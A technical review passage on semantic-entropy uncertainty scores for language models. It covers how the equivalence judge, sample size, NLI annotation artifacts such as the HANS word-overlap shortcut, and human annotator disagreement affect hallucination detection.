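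Their own proposal is a *nearest-neighbour entropy*:

$$\text{SNNE}(q)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(\frac{f(a_i,a_j\mid q)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $f$ is the similarity of two answers to question $q$, and $\tau$ is a scale. An answer with many close neighbours has a large inner sum, which lowers the score. Nguyen and colleagues prove that discrete semantic entropy is a special case of this score, with $f=\tau\ln(1/n)$ for two answers in the same cluster and minus infinity otherwise. The inner sum is then the share of answers in that cluster.

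Nearest-neighbour entropy is meant to fix a problem that discrete semantic entropy has with long answers. If every answer ends up in its own cluster, ten samples always give a discrete entropy of 2.303, whatever the question. Pawar and colleagues found the opposite problem with GPT-5.4, where answers collapsed into a single cluster. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of reading questions, the number of clusters rose with the length of the answers (rank correlation 0.83), and newer models tend to write longer answers. Averaged over five question sets, nearest-neighbour entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.79 for discrete semantic entropy.

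The similarity function behind that result is ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest sequence of words that two texts share and doesn't measure meaning. It gives "Paris" and "the city of Paris" a similarity of 0.4, and "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" a similarity of 0.5, although only the first pair means the same thing. ROUGE-L may still do well because a model that knows the answer tends to word it consistently. But Nguyen and colleagues also used word overlap to decide which answers were correct, so some of the improvement may come from the two measures making the same errors.

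It's hard to say which graded score is best. McCabe and colleagues ranked ten methods by how well they detected wrong answers, and the eigenvalue count had the highest estimated strength, above semantic entropy. Nguyen and colleagues found that the two tied at 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. Li and Du found that the eigenvalue count did worse on average for all four of their models, with 0.782 against 0.807 on that same Llama model. The three studies used different questions and computed similarity differently, so a change of judge might explain some of the disagreement.

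*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) keeps the clusters but drops entailment. It converts each answer, together with its question, into an embedding and clusters the embeddings around representative answers. It chooses the number of clusters using a measure of how compact and well separated they are. Inspecting the representative answers and the distances is easier than working out why DeBERTa rejected a pair. The method has two thresholds, one for how loose a cluster may be and one for when to stop adding clusters. Raveendran and colleagues chose both separately for each model and question set by searching for the values with the best AUROC. This search requires answers already marked right or wrong, which semantic entropy was supposed to make unnecessary.

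The procedure also creates false splits because it uses at least two clusters unless all the embeddings are practically identical. A model that alternates between "Paris" and "It's Paris" will therefore usually get a score above 0.

People can also set the threshold by judging the groupings. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) put answers in the same cluster if their embeddings had a similarity above 0.75, a value they chose after native speakers had evaluated it. They used the same value for English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Their threshold reflects what readers consider the same answer, while Raveendran and colleagues' threshold reflects what best predicts mistakes.

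### Too few samples

Even with a perfect judge, the score can be wrong because ten answers are a small sample. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two meanings, so the true entropy is 0.693, and the program draws only two answers. Half the time they agree and the score is 0, and half the time they differ and the score is 0.693. The average is 0.347, half the true value. Larger samples shrink this bias, but discrete semantic entropy is still too low on average whenever the model's answers can have more than one meaning.

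McCabe and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and four question sets. The true entropy is unknown, so they used semantic entropy with 100 samples as a stand-in. With ten samples, the discrete version was too low on average, and the error was especially large on biomedical questions, some of which have up to 15 reference answers. The estimate was low partly because ten samples can't give a score above 2.303, while a hundred can reach 4.605.

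To correct the bias, they estimate how many meanings the sample has missed. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate the number of species in a forest from a limited number of sightings. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up at all. With $k$ clusters among $n$ answers, $f_1$ of which contain a single answer, the estimated number of meanings is

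$$\frac{kn}{n-f_1}$$

McCabe and colleagues take the larger of this number and the eigenvalue count and use it to adjust the entropy. The adjusted score was closer to the 100-sample value in all 20 combinations of model and question set. For Llama 3.1 8B on biomedical questions, the mean squared error fell from 1.68 to 0.80.

Like the estimator of Ciosek and colleagues, this correction assumes that the clusters are right, and false splits could make it increase the error. Suppose all ten answers mean the same thing, but the judge wrongly puts three of them each in its own cluster. The program counts four meanings, three of which appear only once, and the formula raises the estimate to 40/7, or 5.7, when the correct number is 1. McCabe and colleagues didn't vary the grouping method, and they acknowledge that frequent false splits could make the final score too high overall, even though a small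 sample makes it too low. Their 100-sample reference has the same problem, because a hundred answers give the judge more opportunities to create false clusters.

Drawing more samples does not correct a wrong grouping. If a judge always separates two wordings of the same answer that the model uses 60% and 40% of the time, the score approaches 0.673 as the sample grows. More samples do reduce sampling error. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) had a language model group the answers and used the share of matching answers as a confidence score. Across six models, the gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.436 with four samples to 0.339 with sixteen.

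### Changing only the judge

The cleanest way to find out how much the judge matters would be to keep the answers, the correctness labels and the entropy formula the same, and replace only the judge. Li and Du come close to this. Their method computes two similarities for each pair of answers, one from embeddings and one from an entailment model, and combines them with an adjustable weight. They varied the weight for Llama 3.2 1B and averaged the AUROC over four question sets:

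| Source of the similarity | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Almost entirely entailment | 0.804 |
| Equal mix | 0.809 |
| Almost entirely embeddings | 0.794 |

Replacing almost all of the entailment signal with embeddings lowered the AUROC by about 0.01. The largest difference between any two of these settings on a single question set was 0.026. This probably understates the effect of a full replacement, because a later step uses embeddings whatever the weight. Other choices mattered more. The AUROC was 0.729 with three samples instead of ten, 0.781 with an unfavourable value for a setting in the entropy formula, and 0.794 when each answer was assigned to a single group instead of partly to several.

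Nguyen and colleagues compared three similarity functions in their nearest-neighbour entropy, changing nothing else, on summaries and translations by the small model Phi-3-mini. They measured how much the average quality improves when the most uncertain outputs are removed, and didn't report AUROC for this test. A score of 0 is no better than removing outputs at random, and 1 is ideal. On summaries, with quality measured by an embedding-based metric, entailment scored 0.57, embeddings 0.56 and ROUGE-L 0.64. On translations, the three were within 0.02 of each other. On trivia and other short questions, varying the scale $\tau$ from 0.1 to 100 changed the AUROC by less than 0.01.

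Raveendran and colleagues changed both the judge and the clustering procedure. On Falcon 7B and Llama 2 7B, the AUROC of their method differed from that of semantic entropy by between −0.010 and +0.017. On TriviaQA with the Llama model, for example, it rose from 0.784 to 0.801, and on the reading questions in SQuAD it fell from 0.785 to 0.778. These differences are smaller than the reported margins of 0.02 to 0.04, and the comparison favored the new method because its thresholds were chosen for their AUROC.

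These experiments suggest that for small models and short answers, one reasonable judge detects mistakes about as well as another. That may not hold elsewhere. In Pawar and colleagues' work on handwritten cheques, converting the similarities between answers into clusters left no useful signal.

AUROC depends only on how the questions rank, so it stays the same if a new judge adds 0.3 to every score. This may be why a procedure that almost never allows a single cluster can still do well in these tests. But after that shift, a system that withholds answers scoring above 0.5 would also withhold every answer that used to score between 0.2 and 0.5. Anyone who replaces the judge in a working system therefore has to set the threshold again, even if the AUROC hasn't changed.

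## What entailment models learn from their training labels

DeBERTa, the entailment model that Kuhn and colleagues used to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, learned to recognize entailment from hundreds of thousands of labelled sentence pairs. If the labels correlate with patterns that have little to do with meaning, the model can learn those patterns instead and apply them to the answers it compares.

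### How crowd workers wrote the examples

Most of the training pairs come from two collections. SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset, has about 550,000 pairs, and its successor, MNLI (Multi-NLI), has about 425,000. For both, researchers showed crowd workers a sentence, called the *premise*, and asked them to write three new ones, called *hypotheses*. Given the premise, one had to be definitely true (entailment), one possibly true (neutral), and one definitely false (contradiction). SNLI's premises are photo captions, while MNLI's come from fiction, letters, telephone conversations and other prose.

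Elazar, Basmov and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* that the instructions were short and loose and relied on the workers' common sense. SNLI's guidelines gave the example "Two dogs are running through a field", which entails "There are animals outdoors", is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch". Workers who had to write many such sentences seem to have settled on similar methods: making the premise vaguer, adding a purpose, or denying something. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, for example, the contradiction is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

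These recipes leave *annotation artifacts*, patterns that let a model guess the label without doing the task. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that "animal" and "outdoors", both from the guideline example, are associated with entailment, while "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are associated with contradiction. Length also helps predict the label. In SNLI, half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and a similar share of those with five or fewer are entailments. Workers also seem to have produced many entailments by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

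### Guessing the label from one sentence

Entailment is a relation between two sentences, so a classifier that gets only the hypothesis should do no better than always picking the most common label. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier, fastText, on the hypotheses alone, and Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues did the same with a neural network in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*.

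| What the classifier does | SNLI accuracy | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the most common label | 34% | 35% |
| Reads the hypothesis with fastText (Gururangan and colleagues) | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Reads the hypothesis with a neural network (Poliak and colleagues) | 69.0% | 55.5% |

Poliak and colleagues trained a network that read only the hypothesis, and on six of ten datasets it beat always guessing the most common label. The relative gains were largest on SNLI and MNLI, the two for which people wrote the hypotheses. On SICK, where rules generated the sentences and people only judged the pairs, the network did no better than that baseline. But clues to the label can also appear in sentences that people didn't write. On one dataset that a program had converted from another language task, the hypothesis-only network scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6% for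 models that read both sentences.

These experiments show that the clues exist, but not that a model given both sentences relies on them. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split the test pairs into "easy" ones, which fastText had classified correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" ones, which it had misclassified. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MNLI it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. The gap suggests that the model relied heavily on the clues, although some of the hard pairs may be hard for other reasons. But 64.1% is still far better than guessing among three labels, so the model must have learned something about how the sentences relate.

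Removing the easy pairs wouldn't necessarily help. If researchers removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would appear mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, and a model could learn that pattern instead.

### The word-overlap shortcut

Another shortcut uses both sentences. If entailed hypotheses often reuse the premise's words, a model can do well by assuming that a premise entails anything built from its own words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found 2,158 MNLI training pairs that support this assumption and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could learn these pairs as an exception and keep the shortcut.

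McCoy and colleagues then built a test set called HANS, with 30,000 pairs generated from 30 templates. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. For example, "The doctor near the actor danced" contains the words "the actor danced" but doesn't entail them. They tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, a forerunner of DeBERTa. All four were almost always right when the correct label was entailment. When it wasn't, most of their accuracies were below 10%, whereas guessing would give 50%.

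BERT scored 84.1% on MNLI's own test but only 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". It scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Crowd workers also had some trouble with the sentences, averaging 76%. But their accuracy was about the same whether the right label was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so they don't seem to have used shared words as a shortcut.

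In MNLI itself, though, some of the bias may come from the labels. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, noticed that annotators tend to accept an entailment when the sentences share many words, even if the second doesn't strictly follow from the first. They found only eight such pairs in their sample, so the evidence is suggestive but too limited to measure the effect.

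### Attempts to remove the shortcuts

The most direct remedy is to add training examples in which the shortcut fails. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, about 8% of its original size, and retrained the models. Most then did very well on HANS, and BERT's MNLI score didn't fall. But the new pairs used the same templates as the test. When pairs such as "The lawyer was advised by the actor", which entails "The actor advised the lawyer", were left out of training, BERT got 0% on them. The passive sentences still in its training data included many non-entailments, so it had probably learned to reject passives in general.

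Researchers can also collect harder data from the start. *HypoNLI* (2020) mentions adversarial filtering, which discards examples that a model solves too easily, and annotation over several rounds, in which people write new examples against the current model. It notes that both take more time and money, and instead tries to reduce the bias during training. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019) also tries to reduce the bias during training. It adds a second classifier that predicts the label from the hypothesis alone, then adjusts the part of the model that encodes the hypothesis so that this classifier does worse.

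A common method today is a *product of experts*. It first trains a deliberately biased model, for instance one that reads only the hypothesis $H$. It then multiplies that model's probabilities by those of the main model, which also reads the premise $P$:

$$p(y\mid P,H)\;\propto\;p_{\text{main}}(y\mid P,H)\;p_{\text{bias}}(y\mid H)$$

Suppose the hypothesis contains "never", the correct label is contradiction, and the biased model gives that label a probability of 0.84. Even if the main model has learned nothing and gives each label one third, the combined probability of contradiction is 0.84. The training loss is 0.17, compared with 1.10 without the biased model, so training does little to teach the main model to link "never" with contradiction. Only the main model is used after training.

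*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports an average confidence of 0.84 for contradiction, and the strongest clues to that label were still "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". Turning the debiasing off lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.20 percentage points. A small drop is expected if the test pairs contain the same artifacts as the training pairs, since a biased model loses little accuracy on them.

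*UNMASK* (2026) searches for shortcuts automatically and then uses a product of experts to counter them. With ordinary training, a small BERT model scored 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on HANS pairs where the words overlap and there is no entailment. This debiasing raised the HANS score to 54.3%, roughly what guessing would achieve, and lowered the MNLI score to 83.7%. The 54.3% is an average over three training runs with a spread of about 19 points.

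Newer and larger models seem to depend less on overlap. *JustLogic* (2025), a deductive reasoning test whose current version includes OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also has an overlap shortcut, and a rule that only matches surface text scores 71.8%. On questions where the shortcut can't help, GPT-5.5's lead over Llama 3 70B grows from 24.2 to 34.1 points, because the shortcut had inflated the weaker models' scores far more than GPT-5.5's. Since *JustLogic* is a logic test, not an entailment benchmark, it's only indirect evidence about equivalence judges.

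Training pairs written by language models still contain artifacts. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers work on these pairs too. A classifier trained on one language model's pairs also did much better on other models' pairs than on SNLI, which suggests that the models produce some of the same artifacts.

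None of this improves a pipeline that still uses an older entailment model. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) and *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* both group answers with a version of DeBERTa-large trained on MNLI, without any debiasing step. DeBERTa is a stronger model than BERT and may well do better on HANS, so BERT's scores suggest that DeBERTa could make the same kinds of errors but don't show how often.

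### From artifacts to clusters

The two-way test might seem to protect against these biases, because a wrong "entailment" in one direction isn't enough to merge two answers. Whether it does depends on whether the bias affects both directions. Here are four invented pairs, with the result to expect from a judge that follows the artifacts:

| Two answers | Same meaning? | What the artifact suggests | Result of the two-way test |
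|---|---|---|---|
| "The lawyer for the minister resigned" / "The minister resigned" | No | Entailment from the first to the second only | Correct split |
| "The insurer sued the hospital" / "The hospital sued the insurer" | No | Entailment in both directions | False merge |
| "The bill failed" / "The bill did not pass" | Yes | Contradiction when the second is the hypothesis | False split |
| "Canberra" / "I'm not completely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra" | Yes, if only the city matters | Neutral or contradiction when the second is the hypothesis | False split |

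In the first pair, the second answer consists of consecutive words from the first, so the overlap shortcut wrongly predicts entailment. In the other direction, the hypothesis contains "lawyer" and "for", which the premise lacks, so the shortcut no longer applies and the judge has a good chance of marking the answers as different.

The lawsuit pair has the same words on both sides, so checking the other direction only repeats the mistake. HANS supports this prediction quite strongly. Swapping "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge" gives another pair from the same template, on which BERT scored 0%. A two-way test using that BERT model would therefore merge practically all such pairs, although McCoy and colleagues didn't run one. The prediction is less certain for answers that differ in only one word, such as "Take 5 mg twice a day" and "Take 50 mg twice a day", because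 HANS only covers hypotheses whose words all occur in the premise, and "50" doesn't occur in the first answer.

The two-way test makes things worse for the bottom two pairs, because the judge must recognize entailment in both directions and a single failure splits the cluster. *From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding* (2025) reports a failure in one direction by a small model trained on SNLI. Given the statement that a company "no longer manufactures" a smartphone, the model labelled "The company does not manufacture the smartphone model" a contradiction. The paper analysed only 20 errors, and word overlap was their most frequent cause.

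Checking entailment in both directions can reduce false merges, but it never reduces false splits. Suppose a judge wrongly finds entailment 30% of the time in each direction for answers that differ in meaning. The two-way test merges 9% of these pairs if the errors are independent. If both directions fail on the same pairs, it merges 30%, the same as a one-way test. Now suppose the judge misses 10% of real entailments in each direction. The two-way test then splits 19% of matching pairs if the errors are independent, and 10% if they coincide.

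Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule for biographies, which requires one entailment and no contradiction. This changes which errors get through. A hedged answer can join its cluster if the judge labels one direction entailment and the other neutral. "The bill did not pass" stays out if the negation triggers a contradiction label. The lawyer and the minister now end up in the same cluster, because one wrong entailment is enough if the other direction is neutral.

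### When the input is a question and an answer

The training pairs also look quite different from the texts an equivalence judge compares. Kuhn and colleagues join the question to each answer, then put a separator between the two combined texts. DeBERTa might get "What is the capital of Australia? Canberra" as the premise and "What is the capital of Australia? Sydney" as the hypothesis. Training on photo captions and the full sentences workers wrote about them prepares the model poorly for such input.

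MNLI contains some questions, but they don't help much. Jiang and de Marneffe explain that a question has no truth value, so whether a premise makes it true isn't well defined. Annotators who labelled pairs of questions had no definition for telling "neutral" from "contradiction", and seem to have relied on surface features instead.

Joining the question to each answer could also strengthen the artifacts. In the Australian example, six of the seven words in each text come from the question, so they match whichever text is the premise. If overlap pushes the judge towards entailment, it would do so for every pair of short answers to a long question. A question such as "Which planets have no moons?" would put "no" into every hypothesis, which might push the judge towards contradiction instead.

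The little practical evidence available points away from the overlap prediction. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* initially wrapped each answer in a template with the words "Question" and "Answer", meant to make short answers clearer, but dropped it because it lowered DeBERTa's entailment probabilities and raised the entropy, even for nearly identical answers. The paper attributes this to the unfamiliar format but reports no numbers. Overlap should have caused false merges, but the template caused false splits, so it's risky to predict a judge's errors on answers from a bias that researchers found in ordinary sentences.

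### What audits of answer clusters have found

No published experiment seems to have compared how a biased and a debiased entailment model cluster the same sampled answers. The claim that artifacts lead to wrong clusters is therefore an inference from NLI benchmarks. Several groups have checked clusters for errors but have not tested what caused them.

*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) used a larger DeBERTa model as the judge. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 assessed the clusters, and the researchers reviewed its assessments and put the accuracy at 94%. Most of the errors were false splits between responses that all expressed a lack of knowledge, often through long refusals or phrases such as "I am not sure, but...". The length and negation artifacts could explain these errors, but so could a lack of refusals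 in the judge's training data. *Propaganda AI* (2025) reports that manual inspection found no systematic wrong merges or splits, but gives no error rate.

*Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on false merges. Chejarla used a small DeBERTa model trained on SNLI and MNLI to compare short answers to trivia and search questions. The model merged 9,812 pairs, and one person checked a random 200. Of these, 175 were acceptable, 9 were debatable and 16 (8%) were clearly wrong. Ten of the 16 paired distinct short names, such as "kiwano" with "kiwi" and "bagpuss" with "casper". "Bagpuss" and "casper" have no words in common, so any overlap must have come from the question. The model may also not have learned who Bagpuss is. Chejarla expects a larger model to avoid most of these merges. The audit didn't cover false splits.

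Chejarla also compared this judge, which was trained on several hundred thousand examples of entailment, with a much simpler one that lowercases the answers, strips punctuation and articles, and then requires an exact match. On these short answers, the simpler judge was slightly more useful. With five samples per question, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.824 with exact matching and 0.808 with two-way entailment. With ten samples, the scores were 0.822 and 0.807. The comparison is imperfect because the method grades the answer from the largest cluster, and that answer can change with the clustering. Chejarla also didn't measure how much of the entailment judge's lower score came from wrong merges.

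## When human annotators disagree about meaning

In Chejarla's audit of merged answers, one person called 16 of 200 merges clearly wrong and 9 debatable. The judge's error rate is therefore 8%, or 12.5% if the debatable merges count as errors, and another reader might have sorted the 200 differently. Every test of an equivalence judge has this problem. Entailment models learn from human labels, and researchers also check language models and similarity thresholds against human judgments. The quality of those labels and judgments depends on how much people agree about what a text means.

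### Fifty ratings per pair

SNLI and MNLI have five labels for each of their test pairs, which is too few to tell a careless mistake from a real difference of opinion. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, asked 50 people about each of 500 pairs, 100 from each of five collections. People moved a slider to show how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first, instead of picking a label. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski removed 14 people whose ratings correlated poorly with everyone else's and 37 who had rated too few pairs. This left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

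If people disagree only because they make random errors, the ratings for a pair of sentences should form one bell curve around the true value. If they read the sentences in two different ways, the ratings should form two humps. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings per pair, fitted both kinds of curve to the rest, and checked which better predicted the ten. For most pairs, a single curve was enough. For 20% of pairs, there was a second curve with more than a fifth of the weight. Where the two kinds of fit differed, the one with extra humps usually predicted the held-out ratings better. Random error can't easily explain a second opinion that also appears in ratings left out of the fit. People disagreed, for example, about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful and whether something a person "confesses" has to be true.

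The study also matters for the graded uncertainty scores that use an entailment model's probabilities instead of its labels, because it suggests that a probability of 0.7 doesn't mean about seven readers in ten would accept the entailment. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski compared BERT's probabilities with the spread of human labels, using only pairs where BERT got the majority label right. The mismatch (a cross-entropy of 0.37) was far larger than chance variation would produce (0.03). How widely BERT spread its probabilities depended mostly on which collection a pair came from, not on whether people disagreed about that pair. In one collection it divided the probability among the labels for nearly every pair, while in another it gave almost all of it to a single label for most pairs.

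### A hundred labels per pair

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, went back to the usual three labels and collected 100 annotations per pair. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, covers 1,514 pairs from SNLI and 1,599 from MNLI, plus 1,532 items from a related task about explaining events. They chose SNLI and MNLI pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed, so disagreement is much more common in ChaosNLI than in the full SNLI and MNLI datasets.

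Nie and colleagues wanted to measure disagreement, so they couldn't use agreement between annotators to check quality. Instead, they tested annotators on pairs where more than 95% of people give the same label. About 40% of applicants failed the entry test for the entailment task. Those who passed still received hidden test pairs as they worked, and lost access if their accuracy fell below 75%.

The 100 new labels overturned the original majority for 25% of the chosen SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. For one pair, annotators had to judge whether a woman on a bench wearing headphones is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral, so the old label was probably wrong. In another pair, the first sentence describes a person "gliding with a huge parachute attached to them", and the second describes the person "falling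 to safety with the parachute". The new labels split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral, so neither has a majority.

The entropy of the labels averaged 0.80 on the chosen SNLI pairs and 0.31 on 100 SNLI pairs where the original five annotators had all agreed. The unit appears to be bits, judging by other figures in the paper. A vote of 76 to 24 has an entropy of about 0.80 bits and a vote of 94 to 6 about 0.33, so even the pairs the original five had agreed on had some dissenters once 50 people had looked at them.

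Nie and colleagues then tested nine models trained on SNLI and MNLI, including BERT and its successors. Accuracy fell from about 0.9 on the pairs with the most agreement to about 0.5 on those with the least. A judge's accuracy therefore depends heavily on how many disputed pairs are in its test. The lower accuracy doesn't show that the models misread the disputed pairs, since the "correct" label there is whatever a slim majority picked. The models' probabilities were also a poor match for the spread of human opinion. On the MNLI pairs, giving each label a probability of one third came closer to the human distribution than any of the nine models.

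Under the two-way test, two answers are equivalent only if each entails the other, so readers who disagree about entailment can also disagree about equivalence. If 80 of 100 readers accept that A entails B and 80 accept that B entails A, anywhere from 60 to 80 could accept both.

### Where the disagreements come from

Jiang and de Marneffe went through 450 of the MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI, and 60 others without a majority label, to work out why people disagreed. They found ten causes, which they sorted into three classes: uncertainty in what the sentences mean, gaps in the task's instructions, and annotators' habits. Here is an example of each, with the labels from 100 annotators:

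| Class | First text | Second text | Entailment / neutral / contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain meaning | "Technological advances generally come in waves" | "Advances in electronics come in waves." | 82 / 17 / 1 |
| Gap in the instructions | Jahangir's wife, Nur Jahan, built something for her father, a prime minister of the Mughal Empire | "Nur Jahan's husband Jahangir served as Mughal Prime Minister." | 24 / 45 / 31 |
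| Annotators' habits | "58 percent of Columbia/HCA's beds lie empty" | "58% of Columbia/HCA's beds are empty, said the report." | 97 / 3 / 0 |

In the electronics pair, the answer depends on whether "technological advances" covers electronics. The Mughal pair is a contradiction if both sentences are about the same term of office, but the father and husband could have held the post at different times, and the instructions don't specify which to assume. In the hospital pair, the second text mentions a report that isn't in the first, so strictly speaking it doesn't follow, but nearly everyone accepted it despite the extra words.

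Annotators can therefore agree with each other and still read loosely. Jiang and de Marneffe warn that this habit is a problem for programs that use two-way entailment as a test for paraphrase. A judge trained on such labels could count an answer that cites a source as meaning the same as one that doesn't, even if the model made the source up.

The most frequent cause of disagreement was an inference that is likely but not certain. In one pair, Sir James nods after somebody calls a thing absurd. Of 100 annotators, 63 accepted that "Sir James thinks it's absurd", while 35 chose neutral. The second most frequent cause was word meaning. Both causes are kinds of uncertain meaning, so better instructions alone wouldn't remove most of the disagreement.

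Sorting the disagreements by cause also required judgment. Two annotators with graduate training in linguistics independently checked 110 of the pairs, and their agreement on the causes was 0.69 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. For 11 of the first 400 pairs, neither could find a reason for the disagreement.

### Noise, a distribution or an ambiguity

The traditional response is to treat disagreement as noise and take a vote. Voting corrects carelessness well. After training, ChaosNLI's annotators gave the expected label on about 92% of the near-unanimous test pairs, so roughly 8% of their labels on easy pairs were slips or minority views. If five people each slip independently 8% of the time, a majority will be wrong on only about 0.5% of pairs. The seven people who thought the woman with headphones must be listening to music could all have made slips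 of this kind.

But voting can't settle the parachute pair. Another vote might split 52 to 48 either way, and adding more voters wouldn't help. Cleaning the data before measuring agreement can also hide a real split. *KPQA* (2020), which proposes a way to score generated answers, had ten workers rate each answer from 1 to 5. It treated a rating as noise if its z-score (its distance from the mean in standard deviations) was above 1, and removed up to five ratings per answer. Suppose seven workers give an answer 1 and three give it 5. The mean is 2.2 and the standard deviation is 1.83, so each 5 has a z-score of 1.53. The rule removes all three, and the remaining seven ratings agree perfectly.

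Pavlick and Kwiatkowski argue that models should predict the whole distribution of opinion, as do Nie and colleagues. Their best argument is that the distribution is reproducible. Nie and colleagues had a separate group of 100 people label 200 pairs from each collection. On a distance scale from 0 to 1, the two groups' labels were 0.06 apart on SNLI and 0.07 on MNLI, while the closest models were 0.22 and 0.31 away from the human labels. A system that predicts how much people would disagree can report that prediction, and the application's designers can decide how to use it.

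Collecting 100 labels per pair is expensive, though, and the distribution doesn't show why annotators disagree. When 63 people accept that Sir James finds it absurd and 35 don't, each person may think it's about 63% likely, or 63 may be certain of one reading and 35 of another. Jiang and de Marneffe point out that we can't tell which is true from the labels alone.

Sometimes the distribution of labels also preserves a mistake. Elazar and colleagues asked three workers whether a young man who "finished his case" had finished pleading it. One chose entailment, one neutral and one contradiction. A reader who thinks of a court accepts the entailment, while one who pictures the man packing a briefcase sees a contradiction. Elazar and colleagues argue that neutral is correct because the sentence allows both, but that people find it hard to imagine a second scenario once they have settled on one.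 A model that predicts one third for each label would match these workers and still miss what the sentence means. Across the 76 pairs, each labelled by three workers, Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for several raters) was only 0.24, compared with 0.61 to 0.7 in similar projects. The researchers labelled some of the pairs themselves and agreed no better.

Predicting the opinions of known annotators is at least feasible. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that included 500 pairs of questions from the website Quora. The same four people rated every pair from −5 to 5 for how close it was to a paraphrase. For "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?", they gave −1, −3, 5 and 4. The average, 1.25, is more than two points from every rating. The best system's predictions for individual annotators were off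 by about 0.8 points on average, compared with 3.6 for a baseline that always guessed the most frequent rating. But the three leading systems used explanations the annotators had written, and every annotator in the test also appeared in the training data. The results may not carry over to a judge that must guess how an unknown user would compare two new answers.

Another entry in that competition used semantic entropy to predict disagreement about entailment. It generated 128 explanations for each pair, clustered them with an entailment model, and combined the resulting entropy with embeddings of the text. It tied for first place on the entailment data. The method works as a predictor, although its entailment model was also trained on human labels.

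*From Disagreement to Understanding* (Jayaweera and Dorr, 2025) proposes that systems find and resolve ambiguity before they judge entailment. For example, most people would say that "John likes Mary" and "John doesn't know Mary" contradict each other, but the two are compatible if Mary is a celebrity whom John admires from afar. The proposed system would detect that "likes" is ambiguous, classify the ambiguity, write out a version for each reading, and judge each version separately. This would show why annotators disagree as well as how much. Because the ambiguity is in the text, the system wouldn't need any information about the annotators.

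The plan is appealing for oversight because a chatbot that spots two readings can ask the user which one they meant. But Jayaweera and Dorr acknowledge that they haven't tested it, that no dataset labels entailment pairs by type of ambiguity, and that there is no established way to separate ambiguity from other causes of disagreement.

One experiment also suggests that resolving an ambiguity takes more than extra context. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed people the same comparison as two bare words, as two sentences, or as a paragraph and a sentence. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56 as the text got longer. In one example, people mostly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking, but after reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, many judged the two incompatible. Longer texts are more tiring to judge, which may explain part of the increase.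 The paragraphs also weren't written to settle a particular ambiguity, so asking the user a specific question might still resolve one.

### What a split vote does to an uncertainty score

Suppose a model gives two different answers to a question, five times each, and ten annotators decide whether the two mean the same thing. Seven say yes, which puts all ten samples in one cluster and gives a discrete semantic entropy of 0. The other three say no, which produces two equal clusters and an entropy of 0.693. The average across the ten annotators is 0.208, a value that no individual annotator's judgment produces.

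There are other ways to combine the votes. The program could take the majority verdict and compute one entropy from it. Or it could treat the share of yes votes as a graded similarity and apply the simplified kernel entropy from earlier. The results differ a lot:

| How the votes are combined | 7 say "same", 3 say "different" | 3 say "same", 7 say "different" |
|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict, then entropy | 0 | 0.693 |
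| Entropy for each annotator, then the average | 0.208 | 0.485 |
| Share of yes votes as similarity, then kernel entropy | 0.423 | 0.647 |

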